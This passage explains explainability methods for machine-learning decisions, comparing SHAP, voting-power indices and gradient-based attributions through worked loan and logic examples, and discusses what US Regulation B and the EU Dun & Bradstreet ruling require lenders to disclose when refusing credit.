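The applicant also has two contrastive explanations, {credit, bank, age} and {credit, bank, purpose}. These are the smallest sets of inputs that could alter the outcome if changed. The applicant would lose the loan only by failing on credit, bank and at least one of age and purpose.

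The two lists determine each other, a relationship called hitting-set duality. An abductive explanation must share an input with, or "hit", every contrastive one, because otherwise the outcome could change while the supposedly sufficient inputs stayed fixed. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that hit every contrastive explanation, and the reverse also holds. For example, {age, purpose} hits the first contrastive explanation through age and the second through purpose, and neither input is enough alone.

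For an applicant who fails all four conditions, the lists of abductive and contrastive explanations are swapped. The refusal has two abductive explanations, {credit, bank, age} and {credit, bank, purpose}, and its three contrastive explanations are the three ways to get the loan.

An input is relevant to a case if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. By duality, using contrastive explanations gives the same result. All four inputs are relevant for the approved applicant. If the applicant were 19, only {credit} and {bank} would remain as abductive explanations, so age and purpose would be irrelevant.

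As with OR, a single abductive explanation can leave out inputs that also guaranteed the outcome, and the complete list of explanations for a larger model may be too long to understand. Biradar and colleagues therefore condense the list into one score per input.

### Six sets of scores for one approval

Biradar and colleagues propose three scores. The responsibility index of an input is 1 divided by the size of the smallest abductive explanation that contains it. The Deegan–Packel index is the sum of 1/size over all the abductive explanations that contain the input, and the Holler–Packel index is the number of those explanations. The last two come from the study of voting power, where the counterpart of an abductive explanation is a winning coalition that would lose if any member left.

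The table compares these with leave-one-out scores and with Shapley values for two baselines.

| Score | Credit | Bank | Age | Purpose | Total | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility index | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | How few conditions, including this one, can guarantee the loan? |
| Deegan–Packel | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | How many guarantees include this condition, if short ones count for more? |
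| Holler–Packel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | How many guarantees include this condition? |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Would the applicant lose the loan by failing this condition alone? |
| Shapley, every condition false in the baseline | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 | If the conditions came true in random order, how often would this one secure the loan? |
| Shapley, each condition true half the time | 13/192 | 13/192 | 5/192 | 5/192 | 3/16 | How much does learning that this condition holds raise the chance of approval, on average over all orders? |

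The first Shapley row is based on 24 orders. Credit secures the loan in the six orders where it comes first and the four where it comes second after age or purpose, so its value is 10/24. Age secures the loan only in the two orders that begin with purpose and then age, so its value is 2/24.

For the second, the chance of refusal before anything is known is 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16. Learning that the credit condition holds removes any remaining chance of refusal. That chance is 3/16 if credit comes first, which happens in a quarter of the orders, and 1/8 if credit comes second, after age or purpose, which happens in a sixth. In all other orders it is already zero. The score is therefore 1/4 × 3/16 + 1/6 × 1/8 = 13/192, or about 0.07.

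Both Shapley rows are complete, and both rank credit above age. But credit's attribution is five times age's in one row and 2.6 times age's in the other, for the same rule and applicant. An attribution of 0.07 could also suggest that credit hardly mattered, even though it guaranteed the loan. The attribution is small because an applicant with random answers would get the loan 13 times out of 16.

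The responsibility and Deegan–Packel indices agree here only because each condition belongs to exactly one abductive explanation. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives one example in which the Holler–Packel index does badly and another in which the responsibility index does. In the first, one input is sufficient alone, and two other abductive explanations have five inputs each, four of which they share. The Holler–Packel index is 1 for the sufficient input and 2 for each shared input. In the second, an input that belongs to ten abductive explanations of size three has a responsibility index of 1/3, which is lower than the 1/2 for an input that belongs to a single explanation of size two. The Deegan–Packel index gives the more plausible order in both examples.

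The responsibility index's name can mislead, because Biradar and colleagues take it from Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which measures something different. The degree is based on how many other changes are needed before the outcome depends on the input. It is higher when an input is close to being necessary, while the index is higher when an input is close to being sufficient. Two inputs joined by AND each have a degree of 1 but an index of 1/2, and two inputs joined by OR each have a degree of 1/2 but an index of 1. In the loan rule, all four conditions have a degree of 1/3, because two others would have to fail before the loan depended on any one of them.

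### Why the three indices do not sum to 1

Biradar and colleagues prove that no method of scoring inputs from abductive explanations can make the scores always sum to 1 if it also meets three conditions. The conditions are that irrelevant inputs get zero, that renumbering the inputs doesn't change their scores, and that an input's score depends only on the explanations that contain it and doesn't fall when more of these are added.

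Two sufficient inputs are enough to show the conflict. If {credit} is the only abductive explanation, credit must get the full total of 1. If the bank balance is also sufficient for approval, credit still belongs only to the explanation {credit}, so it still gets 1. The bank balance gets 1 by the same reasoning, which makes the total 2 instead of 1.

Dividing each Deegan–Packel score by the number of abductive explanations, as Létoffé and colleagues do, makes the scores sum to 1. The scores for the loan become 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The credit condition's score then depends on how many other grounds the applicant has. If the lender abolished the bank-balance ground, it would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, although a credit score of 750 would still guarantee the loan. This is reasonable if the aim is to divide responsibility for the approval among the conditions, but it makes the score a poor measure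 of what this condition could do for the applicant.

Biradar and colleagues also report an experiment in which their indices beat SHAP, but it doesn't show whether scores should sum to the prediction. They used a known trick for hiding discrimination, a model that decides by race for realistic cases and by harmless inputs for the unrealistic ones that SHAP generates. On records of criminal defendants in Florida, SHAP ranked race first in 41.6 per cent of the test cases, while each of the three indices did so in at least 86 per cent. Rescaling the indices to sum to 1 in every case would leave their rankings unchanged. The experiment is instead evidence against averaging over unrealistic cases, as SHAP does.

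### Irrelevant inputs with non-zero scores

A more fundamental criticism of SHAP concerns exact Shapley values, with no trickery and no sampling error. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared them with abductive explanations. They expected an irrelevant input to score zero and a relevant one to score something else. Both expectations fail for the function

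(x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₃),

which works like a switch. It returns x₂ if x₁ is 1, and x₃ if x₁ is 0.

When x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the output is 0. The values of x₁ and x₂ guarantee this output, so {x₁, x₂} is the only abductive explanation and x₃ is irrelevant. The value function is the average output when the unknown inputs are fair coin flips.

| Inputs known | Average output |
|---|---|
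| none | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 1/4 |
| x₃ | 3/4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1/2 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1/2 |
| all | 0 |

Adding x₃ first raises the average from 1/2 to 3/4, and this case has a weight of 1/3. Adding it after x₂ alone raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2, with a weight of 1/6. Once x₁ is known, x₃ adds nothing. The Shapley value of x₃ is therefore 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/8. The other two inputs get −1/4 and −3/8, so the three values sum to −1/2, which is the prediction of 0 minus the average of 1/2, as completeness requires.

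If all three inputs are 1, the output is 1, and there are two abductive explanations, {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}. All the inputs are now relevant, but x₁ has a Shapley value of 0. Adding it after x₂ alone raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, and adding it after x₃ alone lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2. These changes cancel, and in the remaining orders x₁ changes nothing.

Neither result violates the dummy axiom, which assigns zero to an input that contributes nothing to any set. In the first case, x₃ contributes to some sets because the averages include cases where x₁ is 0 and the switch selects x₃. Irrelevance is a weaker condition that concerns only which inputs guarantee this output.

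In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no inputs to find out how common such results are. The middle column below gives the share of functions that have the problem in at least one of the 16 possible cases. The last column divides the reported number of problems by the total number of cases. This is an upper limit on the share of cases with the problem, since one case may contain several problems.

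| Problem | Functions affected | Cases affected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant input has a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant input has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant input has a non-zero score and a relevant one has zero | 3.96% | 0.5% |
| An irrelevant input has the largest score of all, ignoring signs | 1.90% | 0.2% |

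The percentages of functions make the serious problems look more common than they are. Non-zero scores for irrelevant inputs are very common, but wrong rankings affect at most a tenth of the cases. Wrong rankings can be much more frequent in particular models. Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six public data sets with six to ten yes/no inputs, and found that an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 3 to 59 per cent of cases, with a figure of over half for three of the data sets.

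The problems also occur in larger models. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), the same two researchers prove that functions with each problem exist for any number of inputs above two or three. The proof establishes only that these functions exist, not how often a bank or hospital would encounter them.

### The reply that SHAP explains a difference from an average

Létoffé and colleagues note that voting-power indices measure how likely a voter is to be decisive, while SHAP measures contributions that start from the model's expected output. They regard this difference as the source of the problem. A defender of SHAP could use the same difference to reply that SHAP explains why an output differs from the average, and that an input can move the average without helping to guarantee the output.

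The reply works well for the switch. When x₁ and x₃ are 1 and x₂ is 0, the value of x₃ is a favourable sign because outputs are higher on average when x₃ is 1. Its positive score reflects this, even though the output is 0.

It also works for Marques-Silva and Huang's main example, in which an irrelevant input gets the largest score. Their decision tree returns 1 only if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three inputs is 1. When all four are 0, it returns 0. The Shapley value of x₁ is then about 0.172, and each of the others gets −0.120. Yet x₁ is irrelevant, because changing it would not alter the output and fixing it does not help to guarantee the output. Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that the score can't be defended by appealing to its sign. However, the score is defensible as an account of how the output differs from the average. An output of 1 is possible only when x₁ is 0, so learning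 that x₁ is 0 doubles the average from 3/16 to 3/8. Its value therefore counts in favour of a 1, and it would be wrong to take it as the main reason for the output of 0.

The reply is less convincing for an example in *Explainability is Not a Game*, the revised version published in *Communications of the ACM*. A college predicts how many extra-curricular activities a student will take up. It always predicts 1 for honours students. For other students, it predicts 0 if they study humanities or science, and if they study arts, 4 for those from rural households and 7 for those from urban ones. For an honours student from an urban household who studies science, the SHAP scores are 0 for honours, 1/12 for the household and −1/2 for science.

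The attributions sum to −5/12, which is the prediction of 1 minus the average of 17/12. Honours status scores 0, even though the prediction would be 1 for any honours student, whatever her subject and household. It scores 0 because learning it first lowers the expected number from 17/12 to 1, learning it after science raises the number from 1/2 to 1, and the weighted changes happen to cancel. If the predictions for arts students were 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 7, honours status would get the largest score, about 0.28, although the predictions for honours students would be the same.

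Being an honours student fully explains why this student's prediction is below average, because the model always predicts 1 for honours students. A score of zero for honours is therefore a poor answer even to the question SHAP is meant to answer. The reply shows that SHAP isn't a failed attempt to measure sufficiency, but it doesn't justify reading the scores as a ranking of how much each input mattered.

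### Changing the value function and keeping the total

The critics later concluded that the Shapley formula wasn't at fault. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) blames the value function and sets out properties that a better one should have. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, use this one:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the output, and 0 otherwise.

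They then apply the Shapley formula as before. In a given order, an input now gets credit only if it completes a sufficient set, which an irrelevant input never does. The table shows the effect on the switch.

| Case | Value function | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1), output 0 | average output | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 | −1/2 |
| | sufficiency | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1), output 1 | average output | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
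| | sufficiency | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 |

The repaired scores are still complete. The full set of inputs is always sufficient, and the empty set is sufficient only if the model is constant. For any non-constant model, the scores therefore always sum to 1 − 0 = 1.

For the approved loan applicant, the repaired scores are 5/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12, the same as the Shapley values with every condition false in the baseline. The two value functions coincide because meeting a condition never counts against an applicant under this rule, so a set of conditions guarantees the loan exactly when it would secure it with all the others false. In models where an input can help or hurt, the two functions can differ. With a baseline of zeros, x₁ in the switch still gets a score of 0 when all three inputs are 1, which fits the complaint of Marques-Silva and colleagues that baselines are inadequate too.

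What to sum and whether to sum at all are therefore separate questions. The repair settles the first in favour of sufficiency but leaves the second open. Credit still gets only 5/12, even though it guarantees the loan on its own, and, as in an OR, each further ground the applicant met would lower that score. The fixed total is also 1 both for this applicant and for someone who barely qualified on a single ground, so it doesn't reflect how secure either approval was.

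A milder repair keeps the averages but replaces the model's output with 1 if the decision matches the one being explained and 0 if it differs. Létoffé and colleagues describe this as a way round some of the limitations. It solves the problem with the honours student, for whom honours gets 1/2 and the other two inputs get 0. It doesn't fix the result for the switch when all three inputs are 1, because the output there is already 1 or 0 and the decision to explain is 1. The averages therefore don't change, and x₁ still gets 0.

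### Scores that count ways to change the outcome

Sufficiency is an all-or-nothing test. Fixing age alone does not guarantee the loan, and neither does fixing nothing, so both have a value of 0, even though fixing age rules out one of the ways to lose the loan. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) proposes scores called AxFi that take this into account.

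Their value function starts from the list of contrastive explanations, Y₁ to Yₙ. Each Yⱼ has a weight wⱼ, the number of ways of changing the inputs in it that alter the output. The value of a set S is

v(S) = (1/n) × the sum of wⱼ over every Yⱼ that shares an input with S.

Fixing any input in a contrastive explanation blocks that way of changing the outcome, so v(S) measures how many ways of changing the outcome are blocked when the inputs in S are fixed. The Shapley and Banzhaf formulas each produce a set of scores from v. The Banzhaf formula gives equal weight to all sets of other inputs.

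The loan rule has two contrastive explanations, each with a weight of 1. Fixing age blocks {credit, bank, age} but not {credit, bank, purpose}, so its value is 1/2. Fixing credit blocks both, so its value is 1. The Shapley formula divides each explanation's 1/2 equally among its three members, so credit gets 1/6 from each explanation and age gets 1/6 from the one that contains it.

| Value function and formula | Credit | Bank | Age | Purpose | Total |
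|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, Shapley | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 |
| Sufficiency, Banzhaf | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Blocked routes, Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Blocked routes, Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |

The second row adds up to 1 only by coincidence, since Banzhaf values have no fixed total. All four rows rank the conditions in the same order, but age and purpose score higher when partial protection counts.

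The weights can also distinguish inputs that have equal sufficiency scores. In Huang and colleagues' example, any two of three inputs are sufficient, so each input has a sufficiency score of 1/3. There is one way to alter the output by changing inputs 1 and 2, four ways by changing 1 and 3, and two ways by changing 2 and 3. In the Shapley version of the new scores, inputs 1, 2 and 3 get 5/6, 1/2 and 1. Input 3 scores highest because fixing it blocks six of the seven ways to alter the output. The scores sum to 7/3, which is the value of fixing all three inputs.

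This refinement depends on how finely the data divide each input. If input 3 had five categories instead of three, there could be more ways to change it, and its score could rise even if its effect on the outcome stayed much the same.

### The cost of exact scores

Scores that respect relevance are hard to compute. For a family of logic circuits called d-DNNFs, exact SHAP scores can be computed quickly, but deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-complete. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that a score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant inputs would immediately settle which inputs are relevant. So no fast algorithm for such a score can exist for these circuits unless P = NP. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* also finds that its proposed value functions are at least as hard to compute as the usual one.

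The indices based on abductive explanations need a complete list of those explanations, which can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For decision trees, polynomial-time algorithms can decide whether an input is relevant, and Huang and colleagues show that such algorithms can also compute their new scores.

For other models, Marques-Silva and colleagues estimate the sufficiency-based scores by sampling random orders of the inputs, enough to keep the error below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. They also use an easier test of sufficiency, which counts a set as sufficient if all the sampled cases that match it have the same output. With n sampled cases and m inputs, each test takes at most about m × n steps.

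They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on tabular data and images of handwritten digits, using the same samples for both methods, and found essentially no correlation. This is a reason for caution when using SHAP to look for sufficient inputs, but it doesn't show which ranking is better, because the two methods divide different quantities.

The easier test gives exact results for the sample but not for the model. Suppose a lender's records contain no refused applicants over 20, but do contain refused younger applicants who wanted to borrow for education. Age would then pass the test as sufficient on its own and get the same score as credit, 1/3. Purpose would get 0, although the rule never approves anyone based on age without also requiring the right purpose.

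## Reasons for refusing credit in United States and European Union law

When several grounds would each justify refusing a loan, the lender has to decide which to tell the applicant. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, govern what the lender must disclose. In the European Union, applicants can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

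### Principal reasons under Regulation B

A US lender that refuses an application must either state its reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Citing internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough under the rule, which BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action* reproduces.

According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must name a principal factor even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a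 notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose the key factors that lowered a credit score they used. The CFPB interprets this as a different duty from giving reasons for a refusal, because the reasons for a low score are not necessarily the reasons for the refusal.

### The scorecard methods and their baselines

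A scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up, so it is an additive model. Under the interpretation, a lender may pick reasons from a scorecard by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The average can be that of all applicants or of those whose total score was at or just above the passing mark. Any other method is acceptable if it gives substantially similar results.

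The shortfall for each factor is the comparison group's average points minus the applicant's points. This is the factor's Shapley value with the sign reversed when the comparison group is the baseline. The shortfalls sum to the gap between the group's average total and the applicant's total.

Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 170.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall against all | Shortfall against just passed |
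|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 35 | 70 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Payment history | 60 | 85 | 85 | 25 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 75 | 65 | 67 | −10 | −8 |
| Total | 170 | 220 | 202 | 50 | 32 |

Credit utilisation, the share of available credit in use, is the main reason in the first comparison, and payment history is the main reason in the second. Both sets of shortfalls are complete, and the regulation permits both methods.

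In machine-learning models too, the factor that contributes most can depend on which applicants are used for comparison. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* describes a simulated applicant with a recent serious delinquency and a utilisation of 53 per cent. When this applicant is compared with a broad sample of applicants who just passed, the delinquency contributes most to the gap. When the comparison is with passing applicants who have more similar delinquency histories and an average utilisation of 27 per cent, revolving credit contributes most.

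### Automatic denial and several grounds at once

Some lenders treat certain factors as sufficient for refusing an applicant, regardless of the rest of the application. The CFPB's examples are a bankruptcy, a bad credit history with the same lender, and being a minor. A lender that refuses someone because of one of these must disclose that specific factor.

This separate rule is necessary because the scorecard methods can miss such factors. If bankruptcy is not assigned any points in the scorecard, its shortfall is zero even when the lender refuses credit because of it.

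Suppose the applicant with 170 points also has a bankruptcy and an earlier default with the same lender, and the lender automatically denies credit for either. The refusal is then the logical OR of the bankruptcy, the default and the low score, so each is an abductive explanation by itself. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3 when the baseline is an applicant who barely passed and has neither automatic-denial factor.

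The lender can't give the low score as a reason, so it must look at the factors behind it. If the reference applicant has the average points of those who just passed, replacing either the utilisation points or the payment-history points with the actual applicant's brings the total below 200. The refusal is then an OR of four inputs, each of which gets 25 per cent, and length of credit history gets nothing. Bankruptcy's share drops from 33 to 25 per cent only because the lender described the score in more detail.

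| Explanation | Content | What the applicant learns about getting approved |
|---|---|---|
| List of reasons | Bankruptcy, earlier default, credit utilisation, payment history | Which problems to address, but not whether solving one would be enough |
| Percentage shares | 25% for each of the four | The same four problems, with the false suggestion that solving one goes a quarter of the way |
| Change needed for approval | No bankruptcy, no earlier default and 30 more points | Everything that has to change |

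The list is better than the percentages because it doesn't assign an amount to each problem. But it still leaves out the most useful fact, which is that fixing only one of the problems wouldn't change the decision. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to disclose this.

The list may also be shorter than the applicant needs. If the lender checks for bankruptcy first and stops there, it never considers the default or the score. A notice that names only the bankruptcy then accurately describes the decision, but an applicant who waits for the bankruptcy to drop off the record will be refused again. Another lender with the same rule might run all the checks and name every ground. Attributions computed from inputs and outputs alone would be the same for both lenders, even though they considered different factors.

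### Machine-learning models and the withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In announcing the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB (2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms. In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the bureau told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons don't accurately and specifically describe the refusal. The law firm Covington objected in *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds with Existing Law* (2023) that the second circular conflicted with existing law and that the bureau had issued it without public input.

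The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed its explicit guidance on complex models but left Regulation B in place, and the official interpretation still requires creditors to give accurate reasons based on the factors they actually used. A further rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists its main changes, which concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not the reasons for a refusal.

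*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study with the research organisation FinRegLab, describes how lenders choose the reasons they give for refusing credit. A lender identifies the features that most raised the applicant's predicted risk, compared with an average applicant, an accepted counterpart or a group of approved borrowers. It then translates these into broader "reason codes" for the notice and adds any grounds from rules outside the model, such as a ban on lending to people with a bankruptcy. A model may use hundreds of features, so reducing them to about four reasons loses a lot of information.

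*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, proposes a method for the first step. The method compares the refused applicant with one accepted reference point and uses the Shapley formula to divide the difference in log-odds of default among the features.

The formula works with any accepted reference point. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use values at or near the best possible, and suggest that medians may be more reasonable. Other options are the nearest point at which the model would accept the applicant, or the nearest one that the applicant could reach by changing only certain features. The last option seems the most useful for someone who wants to reapply, because every feature that stays the same gets an attribution of zero. However, Nair and colleagues point out that the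 boundary between acceptance and refusal is itself an estimate, and that a reference point that varies between applicants may be hard to explain to them.

### Tests of explanation tools

Blattner and Spiess tested several companies' explanation tools and open-source versions of SHAP and LIME on 3,000 credit card applicants whom a model had refused. Each tool had to name the four features that best accounted for each refusal.

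In the first test, the researchers found the applicant who most closely matched the refused one on those four features, and checked whether the model accepted this match. In the second, they changed the refused applicant's four features in a favourable direction and checked whether the model then accepted that applicant. The table gives average results for the complex models.

| How the four features were chosen | Closest matches accepted | Applicants accepted after the changes |
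|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The first test is roughly a test of sufficiency and the second a test of necessity. The SHAP features did very well on the first, since the model refused 96 per cent of the closest matches. On the second, they did better than the alternatives, but most applicants were still refused. This pattern could result from applicants having several problems at once, as in the worked refusal, or from correlated features, which the matches probably also shared. Many applicants were also so far from approval that four changes would probably not have been enough.

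The results are a good reason to prefer some tools to others, but they don't show that the scores need to sum to the prediction. The tools that ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values did worse on the first test, with 15 to 24 per cent of matches accepted, although their underlying scores were just as complete. Such a ranking can include a feature that helped the applicant. In the second test, LIME did better than the largest positive SHAP values on a simple logistic regression, with 16 per cent of applicants accepted compared with 9 per cent.

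Tools of the same kind also gave different reasons. On the complex models, pairs of tools that used the largest positive SHAP values agreed on an average of 1.8 of the four features. Grouping features with similar descriptions raised this to about 2.3, so part of the disagreement was over closely related features, such as different measures of late payment.

In a separate task, companies looked for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. Their proposals for the logistic regression averaged eight changes and succeeded for 80 per cent of applicants, while those for a neural network averaged 137 changes and succeeded for only 27 per cent. Many proposals also required larger changes than anyone in the data had made in a year. An applicant can't learn much about how to get approved under such a model from a notice with four reasons, whether or not the attributions behind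 it are complete.

The data provider had hidden some feature names, so Blattner and Spiess couldn't test the final wording of the reasons, which is the part applicants see.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The leading EU case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Its information also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

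Even if the weights really were equal, this would not have explained her score, because a factor's contribution also depends on the person's value for that factor and on the comparison group.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so she could check the result. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles people in her position to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the standard. Its main purpose is to let the person express a view on the decision and contest it. If the company claims some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person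 may see.

The Court of Justice of the European Union said that the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell CK how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. In its press release, the Court was equally cautious, saying that such information "could in particular be appropriate". Counterfactuals are therefore one acceptable form of explanation, but there is no general duty to provide them.

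The Court's suggestion works well when a refusal has one decisive ground. When several grounds are each sufficient for refusal, it can mislead if the company varies the data one item at a time. The applicant with a bankruptcy, a default and a low score would learn that changing any one of them alone makes no difference, which is true but suggests that none of them mattered. The Court's wording does not limit the variation to a single item, so a company could instead give a contrastive explanation that describes the combined change that would have led to approval.

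A small study from before the judgment suggests that attributions alone may not satisfy lawyers. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for a credit decision, including SHAP values and contrastive examples. They collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. Whether an explanation seemed to comply depended largely on how well it helped people exercise their rights.

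### Whether the law needs scores that sum

Regulation B requires lenders to identify the principal reasons for refusing credit, so they must rank the factors but need not account for the whole score. In a scorecard, an applicant's shortfalls on each factor add up to the total shortfall anyway. A complex model may not score each factor separately, so a lender has to extend the accepted methods by analogy. One reasonable extension is to compute Shapley values relative to applicants who passed, but neither the regulation nor its interpretation requires attributions to sum to the prediction.

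The best argument for completeness in US law is the ban on leaving out a principal reason. If the attributions add up to the whole gap between the applicant's score and the comparison group's, an examiner can see how much of that gap the reasons in the notice cover. This is a useful check on the scored part of a decision, but it can't reveal an automatic-denial factor outside the model or show that the lender chose a suitable comparison group.

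EU law doesn't require attributions to add up either, since the Court's standard is whether the person can understand and contest the decision. Completeness could still have helped CK, because attributions for the score the operator actually used would have had to add up to the difference between that score and the baseline. That would have made it harder for the operator to present her credit standing as very good.

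## A saturated neural network and the case for completeness

The best argument for completeness comes from neural networks whose output has reached a ceiling. Take the function

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

with both inputs at 1. The output is 1, and it would be 0 if both inputs were 0. A very small network can compute this function as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a common building block of neural networks that returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

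The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly, is 0 for both inputs because the output stays at 1 as long as the inputs total more than 1. The leave-one-out scores are also 0, as they are for OR, so both methods wrongly suggest that neither input mattered. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use this network in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to illustrate the problem, which they call saturation. Complete attributions can't all be 0 because they must sum to 1.

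*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the output's response to small changes from each input's contribution relative to a baseline, much as Främling distinguishes importance from influence. In the saturated network, the zero gradients correctly show that a small change would not affect the output, but they don't explain how the output reached 1.

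### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, propose a method that averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x. The attribution of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the saturated network with a baseline of 0, the line runs through the points (α, α), where the inputs total 2α. Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 1/2, and 0 after that. The average gradient is 1/2, so each input gets an attribution of 1/2.

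Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α rises, the output changes at the rate Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change, f(x) − f(x′), and integrating each term separately gives the attribution for that feature.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and completeness provides a check on the result. With five steps in the saturated network, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, only the first two have a gradient of 1. Each input then gets 0.4, and the total of 0.8 falls short, which shows that five steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), a variant that separates an input's direct and indirect contributions, measures this gap for each case without normalising the attributions to the right total, which would hide the error.

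Sundararajan and colleagues also want attributions to sum when people use the output as an amount, such as an insurance premium, and not just to pick the most likely label.

### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation fixes the total by working backwards through the network. As Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it, the output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the prediction. Each neuron j then passes its relevance Rⱼ to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum zⱼ:

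Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.

This keeps the total constant only if the weighted sums have no constant terms, called biases. Most networks have biases, and a bias receives a share of the relevance. The saturated network computes 1 − h, where h, the ReLU's value, is 0 at (1, 1). The bias of 1 therefore receives all the relevance, and both inputs get 0. Ancona and colleagues prove that in any ReLU network, a common version of this rule is equivalent to multiplying each gradient by its input, so it fails under saturation just as gradients do.

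Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share of the relevance to be redistributed to the neurons. If this is done for the output neuron's bias, the ReLU neuron receives a relevance of 1. The ReLU neuron's weighted sum is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so each input gets −1/−1 = 1 and the bias gets 1/−1 = −1. Dividing the bias's −1 equally between the two inputs leaves each with 1/2.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces the gradient at each ReLU with the change in the neuron's value from a baseline, divided by the change in its weighted sum. From the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), the weighted sum falls from 1 to −1 and the value falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2. The connections before and after the ReLU both have a weight of −1, so each input gets (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2.

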